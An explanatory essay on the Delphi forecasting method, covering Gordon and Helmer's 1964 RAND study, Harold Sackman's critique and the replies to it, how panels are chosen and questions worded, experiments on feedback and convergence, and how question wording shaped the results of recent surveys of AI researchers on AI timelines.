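# Criticisms of Delphi Expert Forecasting and Theodore Gordon's Responses

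## How Delphi works and why Sackman attacked it

Delphi is a way of making forecasts by questionnaire. A small team sends questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and never meet. The team then sends the experts a summary of the answers, without names, and asks again, repeating this until the answers stop changing much. For most questions, the experts estimate a date, a probability or a quantity, such as the year by which some technology will exist or the likelihood of a major war within ten years. Planners use Delphi when they have no good theory and have to rely on judgment.

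Theodore Gordon was a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, when he co-wrote the study that made Delphi famous with Olaf Helmer, one of the method's developers at RAND. Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, in 1968, according to the institute's *Our Future History*. Gordon later wrote the institute's first numbered reports. In a 1974 report, also for RAND, Harold Sackman told governments and companies to stop using Delphi.

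RAND had been working on the method since the late 1940s. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) quotes RAND researcher Norman Dalkey's reasons for the design. Anonymity keeps dominant people from swaying the rest. Passing feedback through the organisers cuts out much of the noise of ordinary discussion. A statistical summary gives every member's opinion some weight in the result and reduces the pressure to conform, so a good deal of disagreement may remain at the end. The summary normally consists of the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers).

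### The 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes an experiment that took about a year and looked as far as fifty years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of these respondents had ties to RAND, which ran the study; 35 worked there and seven more were consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14.5 came back per panel per round. A typical median therefore rests on about fifteen people, although the study collected 348 completed questionnaires in total.

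The science panel was first asked an open-ended question about which inventions and breakthroughs the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. The organisers condensed the replies into 49 items. In the second questionnaire, each expert divided 100% probability for each item among a series of future periods, and the organisers used this to calculate the year by which that expert thought the item had an even chance of happening. They judged that ten items already showed reasonable agreement, and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. From the other 39 they picked 17, at their own discretion, to ask about again.

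Two of those 17 show what happened next. Each cell gives the median year, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Personality control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

For the heredity forecast, the median barely moved, while the range shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20. For the drugs forecast, the range shrank from 66 years to 53 and then to 20, and the median moved 67 years earlier.

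Gordon and Helmer were right not to treat the narrower ranges and shifted medians as evidence that the experts had learned from one another, because the questions had changed during the study. The first item started as chemical control over "heredity" and ended as the feasibility, "not necessarily acceptance", of control over some hereditary defects. The second started as the popular use of personality control drugs and ended as widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs other than alcohol to produce specific changes in personality. The panel's membership had also changed. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the sharper wording had helped to narrow the ranges, and they were even less sure what had moved the medians.

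Before the last round on the drug item, the panel read the minority's argument that it would take fifty years or more, because research on such drugs had barely begun and hostile public opinion would cause delays. Oddly, the median then moved seventeen years earlier. The panel may have found these reasons weak, or it may have been answering a different question by then.

An item from the automation panel shows the same difficulty more clearly. It was in effect an early AI timeline, a forecast of when machines will reach a stated ability. The first version was about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". The organisers replaced this with a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with a range from 1985 to 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only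 being able to respond to printed questions, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984–2000. The panel agreed more closely by the end, but about a much less significant event than the one in the first version.

Across all the repeated questions in four of the panels, the final range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. That figure somewhat overstates the convergence, because the organisers had dropped a number of questions that they thought unimportant and that had drawn widely divergent first answers.

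### The objections its authors raised

The 1964 report already contains much of what critics later said about Delphi. Gordon and Helmer discussed the weaknesses of their procedure for several pages and tried to separate the mistakes they could correct from the faults inherent in the method.

Some of the problems were procedural. People dropped out and others joined. The two months between rounds were too long and gave respondents time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The study should also have had a panel on international relations. Ambiguity was harder to fix. The authors wrote that perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and some asked for an exact date for a development that would come gradually, but legally precise wording would have driven respondents away. Expertise was also uneven, because no one could be equally expert across a panel's whole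 field, and volunteers from other panels diluted it further. The authors preferred to address this by having respondents rate their own competence on each question, but did not know how to compare one person's self-rating with another's.

They also addressed the complaint that a median hides the forecast of a lone panelist who turns out to be right. They accepted this as a criticism of how they had applied Delphi, but not of the method itself. Delphi asks dissenters for their reasons and lets the panel judge them, but the organisers had not pressed hard enough for those reasons or given other panelists a proper chance to challenge them. Sackman later turned this complaint into a much broader charge of false consensus.

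One panelist had raised a more philosophical worry. If publishing a forecast can make an event more or less likely, then stating a probability can change that probability, and forecasting seems circular. Gordon and Helmer answered mathematically. Let f(x) be the probability that the respondent would give the event if the public had heard that its probability was x. As x increases, f rises if the forecast is self-fulfilling and falls if it is self-defeating. Either way, as long as f is continuous, there is at least one value x₀ for which f(x₀) = x₀, because a continuous curve that crosses the unit square from left to right must meet the diagonal. As an invented example, suppose that f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x because warnings of a crisis make people act to prevent it. The respondent should then say about 53%, which remains correct after publication. This resolves the circularity, but it doesn't stop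 respondents from shading their answers in the hope of influencing events, a temptation that Gordon and Helmer admitted was real.

Their summary adds the objections that the method may be inherently too unreliable and that it cannot account for the unexpected. Their general defence was that all these faults apply "with even greater force" to less systematic ways of using intuitive judgment. Governments and firms already rely on such judgments to plan decades ahead, so they should collect them carefully.

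That is a sensible argument for trying Delphi, but it depends on a comparison that the study didn't make. Gordon and Helmer called it a moot point whether Delphi produced more agreement, or more rational agreement, than a round-table discussion. They did not claim that their forecasts were reliable, and they closed with a list of research that was still needed, including ways of selecting experts and a study of how far social pressure, rather than good reasons, brings opinions together.

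### Sackman's case

Ten years later, Sackman (1974) argued in *Delphi Assessment* that Delphi had spread to business, education, medicine and government without most of that research. In his account, RAND had treated the method with some caution until the 1964 study made it internationally known, after which "shaky hypotheses" turned into axioms. He read about 150 of the several hundred studies in the literature. He criticized what he called conventional Delphi, a questionnaire in two or more rounds with anonymous answers, statistical feedback and sometimes written comments.

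Sackman measured Delphi against the standards for educational and psychological tests that the American Psychological Association published in 1966, after five years' work with two other professional bodies. The standards call for a test's publisher to give evidence of validity, meaning that the scores match some outside fact, for every kind of inference the publisher recommends. If nobody has checked long-term predictions against outcomes, the publisher must say so. The standards also call for figures on reliability (how closely a repeat of the test gives the same result), a description of the people tested, and a warning if they were volunteers.

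Delphi reports did badly by this measure. Sackman pointed out that even the 1964 study offered only medians, quartiles and some descriptive plots, and he called the step from pooled opinion to future events "strictly an act of faith". Few investigators gave standard errors, and many did not say how they had chosen their experts or what qualifications the experts had. Sackman also argued that the experts were poorly chosen and the questions vague, but his case from the test standards would hold even if neither were true, because it concerns whether anyone had checked the instrument.

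Sackman's treatment of reliability shows that his case was strong but that he tended to overstate it. Martino, a Delphi practitioner, had cited a 1969 study by McLoughlin in which two panels dated the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the panels' medians had a standard deviation of 3.54 years, which Martino called highly consistent. Sackman doubled this figure to get a margin of seven years either way, and thought a fourteen-year band very poor for events less than twenty years off. But the difference between two medians includes the errors of both panels. If those errors are independent and of equal size, the standard deviation for one panel is 3.54 divided by √2, or about 2.5 years, and the band is closer to ten years than fourteen. That is still wide, and agreement between two panels would not show that either was right.

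Sackman judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He considered recommending higher standards, but instead advised institutions, companies and governments to drop the method until experiments had established its principles and main uses. In the meantime, he said, they should hire social scientists trained in psychological measurement. He made an exception for Delphi as an informal exercise to stimulate thought.

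Sackman hedged his criticism more than his reputation suggests. He acknowledged that he had not read all the literature, especially on applications of Delphi, and that he had used examples to reason from the method to how it was practiced. He called the conclusion that most Delphi studies' results were probably unreliable and invalid "suggested, but not proven". He also acknowledged that his criticisms might not apply to variants of the method, and that he had not systematically compared Delphi with rival techniques such as simulation or trend extrapolation.

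Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi as better than the alternatives, and Sackman did not test that defence. He recommended replacing Delphi with "demonstrably superior" questionnaire techniques, but he cited no trial in which such a questionnaire had forecast events better than a Delphi panel. He established that Delphi's users had not done the checks needed to justify confidence in their results, but not that they would have done better with another method.

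### Do the test standards apply?

Sackman expected the objection that Delphi is not a psychological test. He answered that the standards he had chosen deal with sampling, controls, reliability and validity, which apply to any experiment on human subjects. He also noted that studies of prediction from 1938 and 1950, on which Delphi's inventors had drawn, discussed their own limits in the same terms.

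Sackman rejected the argument that Delphi is a tool and so doesn't need to be validated again for each use. He agreed that this is true of rulers and voltmeters, but said that a questionnaire's results depend on the conditions under which people fill it in. If the instructions or the respondents change, its earlier record is no longer evidence that it works. He also anticipated the objection that Delphi had only ever been an aid to thinking. He credited the investigators who had said so in print, but could point to many more who published their results as forecasts or as the considered opinion of experts.

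Sackman's criticism of Delphi's validity was stronger than his criticism of its sampling. A psychological test measures something about the people who take it, so it matters whether they represent a wider population. A forecasting panel answers questions about the world, so its organiser does not need a representative sample of physicists to find out when fusion will work, and might do better with five unusual ones. Sackman replied that Delphi really measures attitudes towards the future, in which case the sampling rules do apply, but practitioners would not have accepted that description. His demand that forecasts be checked against outcomes holds either way. Gordon and Helmer had themselves proposed a statistical model that would treat the expert panel as "a measuring instrument", with an error distribution for each respondent, which makes it harder for Delphi's defenders to object when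 critics ask how large the panel's errors are.

### The replies

Delphi's defenders replied in 1975 in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Coates wrote "In defense of Delphi", and another reply was titled "Consumerism comes to Delphi". OBrien reports that Helmer said Sackman had written a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. The complaint about tone doesn't answer Sackman's argument. The charge of misconception would matter more, but only so far as it applies to the demand for validation, and Helmer partly conceded that point. He rejected Sackman's criticisms completely, but he granted that Delphi was open to many justified ones and called for much more research on how to collect expert judgment.

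Another commentator, Twiss, addressed the substance more directly. In OBrien's summary, Twiss held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but that nobody could dismiss them entirely because the report carried RAND's name. This is a fair criticism of the claim that most Delphi results are bad, which Sackman had admitted he could not prove. It does not answer the complaint that nobody had shown the results to be good, and the people who offer the forecasts bear the burden of showing that.

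Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, took a position that avoids the dispute over test standards. Linstone was senior editor of the journal that carried the replies, and Helmer wrote the book's foreword. The editors decline to define Delphi in detail because they believe that something that can be explicitly defined has stopped progressing. They describe it generally as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and they call its design and use "more of an art than a science". If that is all Delphi is, a reliability coefficient is irrelevant to it, much as it would be to a committee meeting.

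A procedure that helps a group think may be well worth having, but it gives a planner no particular reason to believe that fusion power will arrive in 1986, the science panel's median forecast in 1964. Sackman had already accepted Delphi as an informal exercise, so defending it as an aid to thinking concedes most of his case against its forecasts. In the book, Linstone also lists eight pitfalls, including illusory expertise, sloppy execution and overselling, all of which Sackman had complained about. O'Brien's 1978 review of the evidence also concluded that Delphi's validity had still not been established.

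Gordon appears never to have published a direct reply to Sackman, and Helmer, Coates and the others did not speak for him. He addressed the same problems one at a time in his later writing on method, while he was still running panels.

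## Choosing the experts and wording the questions

Sackman thought most Delphi organisers chose panelists the easy way, by inviting people they knew and people their acquaintances recommended. Strangers refuse more often and drop out sooner. He argued that a panel recruited through personal contacts is likely to think alike and have a stake in the field it is forecasting, so it will expect big developments early. He cited Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who ran a Delphi on multinational computer systems and admitted that their 56 eminent panelists were probably inclined to promote the field. Dropouts can bias a panel further. Michael Bedford, who ran Delphi studies at Bell Canada, found that the people who left one of his panels had been more critical of the study than those who stayed.

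Sackman's worst example is a Delphi study that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little ran for the US health department, seeking a consensus on how much asbestos factory air could safely contain. The options ranged from 2 to 30 fibres per cubic centimetre. Sackman learned of the case from a colleague's memo about a 1973 *New Yorker* article. According to the article, Dr. Selikoff was the only member of the health panel who had neither been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry nor accepted its support for research. Selikoff asked why anyone should guess at the biological effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown them.

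An ordinary committee with the same members would have been just as compromised, so we can learn little from the case about anonymous rounds and feedback. But anonymity makes a stacked panel harder to notice, since the organiser can publish the result as the view of unnamed experts. Organisers could at least publish a statistical profile of the panel without revealing who said what.

### Do experts do better than lay people?

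Sackman also doubted that expertise helps much in forecasting, at least on social questions. He relied partly on two 1938 studies, by McGregor and by Cantril, which together had more than 600 respondents. Neither found a statistically significant difference between professionals and laymen, or between teachers and students, in predicting social events. People's predictions followed their attitudes to the subject.

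In 1950, Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick put 152 questions about social and technological events to 26 people, who ranged from senior professionals to laymen, and also tested their general knowledge. On short-term predictions, the better-informed half averaged 56% correct and the other half 50%. Sackman noted that the difference was not significant and called it trivial at most.

That is weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference, because with thirteen people in each half, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. If individual scores within each half had a standard deviation of ten percentage points (an invented figure), the six-point gap would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The data would then be consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for the better informed to a fourteen-point advantage.

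Sackman treated Campbell's 1966 study of economic forecasts in much the same way. The more experienced of two groups gave the more accurate forecast 20 times and the less experienced group 10 times, with two ties. Sackman considered this result marginal because it reached only the 10% level of significance. The evidence is weaker still because the economic indicators overlapped, but the more experienced group's success in two-thirds of the untied comparisons does not suggest that experience is useless.

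Bedford ran a two-round Delphi on the future of communication services in the home with 25 housewives and 26 experts in communications, consumer behaviour, sociology and futurism, and found "remarkably few differences" between the two groups. His study looks more damaging to Delphi because it compared experts with lay people within the method itself, but it shows only that the groups agreed, and both could have been right or both wrong. The housewives were also a poor choice of non-experts for this subject, since they probably knew more than most of the experts about what people would use at home.

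The agreement Sackman found between his students and the RAND panel may mean little. Over several years, he asked graduate classes of about a dozen to rank the automation and science items from the 1964 study in the order they expected them to happen. Their rankings typically had a correlation of about .70 with the order of the panel's median dates. But a rank correlation ignores the dates themselves, so a student who expected every event thirty years later than the panel did would still have scored a perfect 1. The students also answered about six years after the panel, and Sackman had neither shuffled the items nor standardised the instructions. He said that he claimed no validity for the exercise and was using it to suggest a hypothesis.

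Sackman was less careful in his summary, where he wrote that experts and non-experts "consistently give indistinguishable responses" on social matters that touch common values. His evidence was mostly a failure to find differences. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about biased panels, because the asbestos panel's ties to the industry would not matter if it made no difference who answered. He also reported that medical researchers and clinicians had given systematically different forecasts in a study by Derian and Morize, and he expected antagonistic groups to disagree. A fairer conclusion is that who answers can matter a great deal, but that Delphi's users had not shown that people with the right credentials give more accurate answers.

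### How Gordon would choose a panel

Gordon set out his approach in "The Delphi Method", a chapter for the handbook of the Millennium Project, an international futures research group. He wrote that a Delphi needs "non-representative, knowledgeable persons", whereas an opinion poll needs a representative sample. A Delphi's results therefore do not predict what a larger population, or even a different Delphi panel, would say.

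Gordon's answer removes the need for random sampling, but it gives planners no way to estimate how different a second panel's date might have been. He saw the value of a Delphi mainly in the ideas and arguments it collects.

Gordon's advice addresses several of Sackman's complaints about recruitment. Organisers can search the literature and ask institutions or other experts for names, but he warned that these routes miss people who have not published and can lead to cliques. He suggested advertising for panelists and asking professors about bright students. For a forecast of a crewed landing on Mars, he would include rocket scientists and geologists, and also people who think the landing is a bad idea. He also advised organisers to list the skills the study needs and check which ones each candidate has.

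Sackman had complained that nobody matched the skills a question requires to the skills of the people answering it. Gordon's "lock-and-key" scheme uses a score to match them. The organisers decide which attributes a question requires and give each one a weight. Panelists report which of these attributes they have when they join, and a panelist's score is the sum of the weights for those attributes. In Gordon's made-up example, the ideal respondent is a materials scientist with broad interests and some experience of policy and forecasting.

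| Attribute | Weight | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 5 | | 5 | 5 | | |
| Materials | 10 | | 10 | | 10 | |
| Generalist | 3 | | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Science policy | 2 | 2 | | 2 | | |
| Technological forecasting | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Score | 21 | 3 | 18 | 11 | 13 | 0 |

The organisers would send the question to the highest scorers. Person 4 beats Person 3, who has four of the five attributes, only because knowledge of materials has a weight of 10. If that weight were 7, Person 3 would score higher. Gordon also mentions a cut-off, such as 90% of the top possible score. Here that would be 18.9 out of 21, and even Person 2 would miss it.

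The scheme makes the choice of experts explicit, so critics can dispute it. It would have helped in the asbestos case only if the organisers had added a line for conflicts of interest. It measures experts' relevant background, which may or may not correlate with forecasting accuracy.

Gordon was more doubtful about asking people to rate their own expertise and giving more weight to those who rate themselves highly. He knew of weak evidence that this helps on obscure factual questions like those Dalkey used in his experiments. But for many questions about the future, experts may not exist. Even where they do, he wondered whether their answers should carry more weight, since people who knew how to solve poverty, for example, would presumably have done so by now. People with good ideas might also keep quiet if they first had to declare themselves ignorant.

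Gordon considered choosing people by their forecasting record instead, much as a baseball team looks at batting averages. This method comes closest to what Sackman wanted, because it ties expertise to results. Gordon saw that such records would take years to build, that some people would have made many more forecasts than others, and that it is often hard to tell afterwards whether a forecast event has happened, which is a result of how the questions are worded.

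### Inkblots of the future

Sackman compared the typical Delphi question to the inkblots that psychologists show to patients. He argued that a one-sentence description of a complicated future event is so vague that each expert imagines a different event and then estimates when it will happen. Psychologists publish tables of the most common responses to an inkblot, but they don't treat those responses as evidence of what the blot depicts.

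Sackman's example is the question "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" The answer could be the sixteenth century for someone thinking of printed books, the late nineteenth century for the telephone, the 1920s for radio or the 1950s for television. Someone thinking of two-way computer services in the home might say the 1980s, or the twenty-first century if those services must reach the whole industrialised world. Sackman admitted that he had made the example extreme on purpose.

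He thought haste made the vagueness worse. As a panelist for Bell Canada, he timed himself on a 207-item questionnaire that the organiser said should take no more than an hour. He took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in such judgments. On another questionnaire, he wrote notes to justify his answers and took nearly three hours, or about two minutes per item. He was only one respondent, but anyone answering 207 items in an hour would have little time to think about each. Martino recommended no more than 25 items.

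McGregor's 1938 study shows how much the background information in a question can affect the answers. He asked people to estimate the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. Without any figures, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When he gave people the true membership for past years, it ran from 33,000 to 38,000, and when he gave them figures five times too high, it ran from 160,000 to 180,000. The false figures led people to agree closely on a badly wrong answer. This supports Sackman's demand that organisers give panelists an accurate account of the present before asking about the future, and is a good reason not to read a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

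Experts can also disagree widely about a clear question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Murphy and colleagues on whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short published list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. They had much the same event in mind and disagreed about how likely it was. Sackman accepted that a question about the first moon landing was clear enough to check. His objection therefore applies to vague questions, which were common in Delphi studies but which organisers can avoid by asking about narrower events.

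Gordon's advice is mostly about wording the questions. A small group should fill in the questionnaire before the panel sees it and tell the organisers how they understood each question. Each question should ask about only one event. Gordon's bad example asks when bicycles will be made mostly of plastics and used in urban transport. Two people may give different dates because they disagree about plastics or about cities, and the organisers can't tell which from the answers. He also recommended asking the same thing in different ways and comparing the results, because wording can affect answers. For example, people choose differently between medical treatments when they hear survival rates than when they hear death rates.

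Some questions should not go to a panel. The number of Americans over 70 in 2050 can be calculated by assuming that current trends in births, deaths and migration continue, so experts should be asked only whether they will. Selikoff made this kind of complaint about the asbestos panel. To forecast the size of a market, Gordon preferred to ask experts which developments would change it, how likely each one was and how large its effect would be, and then to calculate the total with a quantitative model. This at least exposes assumptions that a single quick answer would hide.

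### Forecasts that depend on one another

Even when questions are well worded, a panel that answers each one separately doesn't account for how one event can make another more or less likely. Gordon and Hayward addressed this in 1968, six years before Sackman's report, with cross-impact analysis. Experts estimate the probability of each event on a list, then judge for each pair how much one event would raise or lower the probability of the other. A computer picks an event at random, decides by a random draw whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events, and continues until it has decided them all. After many such runs, the share in which an event happened is its new probability. In a hypothetical case, experts might give cheap desalination an even chance and large-scale desert farming 20%, but raise the farming estimate to 50% if desalination arrives. The two events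 would then occur together in more of the runs than the separate forecasts suggest.

Sackman complained that Delphi results were a mixed bag of unconnected items, and Gordon had by then published one way of connecting them. His method requires a judgment for each ordered pair of events, so a list of 49, the number the 1964 science panel started with, needs 2,352 judgments. If experts are already answering in 19 seconds, more questions will not make their answers more considered, and running the method a thousand times will not make a vague event clearer.

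RAND's current advice on Delphi keeps Gordon's view of panels. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) describe the method as asking a "hand-picked" group of anonymous experts the same questions several times. They do not describe the group as a random sample. The manual covers when to use Delphi, which type to choose, and how to design, run and report a panel. It includes a checklist-style tool for planning a study or appraising a finished one. Khodyakov and colleagues wrote it because guidance on conducting rigorous Delphi studies was still lacking, almost fifty years after Sackman made the same complaint.

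### The surveys of AI researchers

Respondents to the largest surveys on AI timelines answer only once and do not see one another's answers, so these surveys are not Delphi studies. Their organisers still have to choose experts and word questions. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has led four of these surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest, from 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives a detailed description of the previous one, from 2023, which had 2,778 respondents.

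Grace's team chose respondents in a way that Sackman would have preferred to hand-picking. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that for the first edition, in 2016, the team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. In 2023, they wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 15% took part. An earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, had relied on much narrower groups. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose members work on what they were forecasting, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

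A response rate of 15% could allow considerable bias, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that it is normal or high for a survey this large. The organisers paid respondents $50, sent many reminders, and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. They also looked up details of people who had not replied. Women took part at 66% of the overall rate, and people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia at 84%. People in the Asian-educated group expected human-level AI earlier than others did, so their lower participation would make the survey's forecast dates slightly later. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) adds that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author.

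People with a special interest in AI risk might have been more likely to answer, so another check looked for their influence on the results. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was the same among those who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% figure, but it does not show that the respondents forecast well. Someone can know machine learning well enough to publish a paper on it without being able to predict when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job, and AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable.

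The wording of the questions mattered much more than these differences between groups. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which each had a 50% chance of arriving, according to the pooled forecast.

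| Edition | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

People drawn from the same population gave dates about seventy years apart for nearly the same event. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left for people. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only what was feasible. The questions asked first may explain part of it. Before forecasting full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That could well have made them more cautious. Whatever the cause, a larger sample would not have narrowed the gap.

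The organisers published the forecast for high-level machine intelligence in *2022 AI expert survey results* and admitted there that leaving out the full-automation answers biased it. Newspapers and policy papers that quote only the earlier date usually omit this admission.

The organisers also varied how they asked for a date. AI Impacts explains that in 2023, half of the respondents asked about machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms should produce the same forecasts, but people tend to give later ones when asked for probabilities. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance gave a median of 40, while those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

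This result quantifies Sackman's inkblot objection. Grace's team could measure the effect only because they asked the same thing in different ways, which is the kind of advice Gordon gave. A Delphi panel of fifteen people is too small to split between wordings, so its organisers would probably never learn that another version of the question would have moved the median by decades. The published 2047 date also averages over the year and probability forms of the question. To produce it, the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps call for judgment, so the date depends on the analysts' choices as well as the researchers' answers.

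## Showing experts each other's answers

Sackman thought that showing Delphi panelists each other's answers mostly teaches them which answer to give, although organisers hope the experts will learn from one another. Panelists know that the organisers will publish the final median as the group's best estimate, so seeing a median in effect shows them the "correct" answer. Those far from it may have to write a justification, which those near it don't have to do. By the third or fourth round, holdouts also risk making everyone answer the same questionnaire again. Sackman called the resulting agreement "specious". He said that in an authentic consensus, people agree because new information and argument have improved their understanding.

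He also objected that the usual formulas for a margin of error assume independent answers, and only the first-round answers are independent. Suppose fifteen experts give dates with a standard deviation of 20 years, and each then moves halfway to the group's average. The standard deviation falls to 10 years, and the standard error of the average appears to fall from about 5.2 years to 2.6. But the average hasn't moved, so the forecast is no more accurate than before. The ranges in the 1964 study could have narrowed in this way even if the questions had stayed the same.

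### A light that does not move

Sackman's main evidence for conformity was an experiment Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light. With nothing to compare it to, such a light seems to drift by up to 20 degrees. His subjects first estimated the movement individually, and their estimates differed widely. They then repeated the task in groups of two or three, hearing one another's estimates, and nearly agreed by the third group session. Sackman pointed out that Delphi panels also tend to settle after three or four rounds. Sherif could also push the estimates up or down by telling people they were guessing too low or too high, and Sackman thought a Delphi organiser could do the same by choosing which comments to pass on.

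Sherif's experiment shows that people can converge without learning anything, since the light never moved and nobody in the room knew more than anyone else. Delphi panels may converge for a different reason. Experts on fusion may each know different things, so one who finds that fourteen colleagues expect a much later date has some reason to reconsider. Sherif's subjects also announced their estimates in front of one another, which created a pressure that Delphi's anonymity should reduce.

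Sackman's other analogy was an experiment in which McGregor gave 246 people false figures for Communist Party membership. They had already answered once without any figures, so Sackman compared their second attempt to a second Delphi round. The share who answered between 150,000 and 200,000 rose from 7% to 76%. But McGregor had told them that the figures were the party's past membership, and it is reasonable to rely on a record, whereas a Delphi median is only the opinion of colleagues.

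The group's first guesses, made before McGregor misled anyone, are more troubling for Delphi. About three-quarters of the group guessed 100,000 or more, when the true figure was about 35,000. If McGregor had honestly reported the median, he would have given them a target of at least 100,000, nearly three times the true figure.

### Do medians move towards the truth?

Neither analogy shows how often feedback makes a group's answer worse. Dalkey had tried to measure this at RAND in 1968, using questions whose answers he could check. In Dalkey (1969), *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*, groups of students, mostly from UCLA, answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They then saw their group's median and quartiles and answered again.

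Almanac facts were not an obvious substitute for forecasts, so Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, repeated the exercise with economic, political and population figures that nobody yet knew. They put 151 UCLA students into eight groups and asked for predictions up to about six months ahead. Four groups answered each of the 40 questions, and Dalkey and Brown later found satisfactory answers to 32 of them. The table counts what happened to each group's median on those 32 questions between the first and second rounds.

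| Questions | More accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate | Share of changes that were improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almanac, 1968 experiments | 89 | 80 | 51 | 64% |
| Short-range predictions | 45 | 69 | 14 | 76% |

Medians that moved usually moved toward the correct answer, and the forecasts did at least as well as the almanac questions. This counts against Sackman's suggestion that Delphi only produces agreement. But the 128 prediction results are weaker evidence than they look, because four groups of similar students probably made similar mistakes on the same question.

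Conformity may explain some of the improvement. Dalkey noted that if everyone moved to the median, the median would stay where it was. The median improved because people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than people who changed. In an invented example, the true answer is 90. Ten people who will keep their answers have an average of 100, and ten who will change theirs have an average of 200, so the group's average is 150. If the second ten move halfway towards 150, their average falls to 175 and the group's falls to 137.5. The group's average is now closer to the true answer, although the people who moved learned only what the others thought.

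This works only if the stubborn people are the better informed. On a panel of enthusiasts for a technology, the most stubborn may be those with the largest stake in it, and the same process would move the group away from the truth. Dalkey's model also explained only part of the improvement he observed. Answers further from the truth tended to change more, even among answers equally far from the median, so some people may have been drawing on knowledge they had not used the first time.

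The improvement was also small. Dalkey and Brown measured error by the ratio between the median and the true answer. In the groups that gave a single estimate for each prediction, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in the first round and 2.6 in the second. The answers converged much faster than the error fell, and on 29 of the 32 questions the error grew relative to their spread, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey had already found that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer, and concluded that his groups converged too much.

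Sackman was largely right about the final range but too pessimistic about the final median. A planner might reasonably prefer the second-round median to the first, but should not use the second-round range as a margin of error. Dalkey proposed telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, which would encourage outliers to reconsider without giving them a number to aim for.

Dalkey tested whether adding written reasons to the statistics made answers more accurate. He asked the outliers in one group to explain their answers and showed the whole group a summary before the third round, while a control group saw only medians and quartiles. The reasons did not improve accuracy. But students who don't know how many telephones Africa has are unlikely to have good reasons for their guesses, so this is a poor test of what an engineer could learn from another engineer's objection.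 Every group in the 1971 experiment received feedback, so Dalkey and Brown could not tell how much people would have improved if merely asked again.

### Delphi against a meeting

Gordon and Helmer had left open whether Delphi was better than a round-table discussion. Dalkey compared the two with ten graduate students, in two groups of five that alternated between the methods. Delphi gave the more accurate answer on 13 questions and discussion on 7. A fair coin tossed 20 times would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Sackman objected that Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random, even though a discussion needs a good leader to go well.

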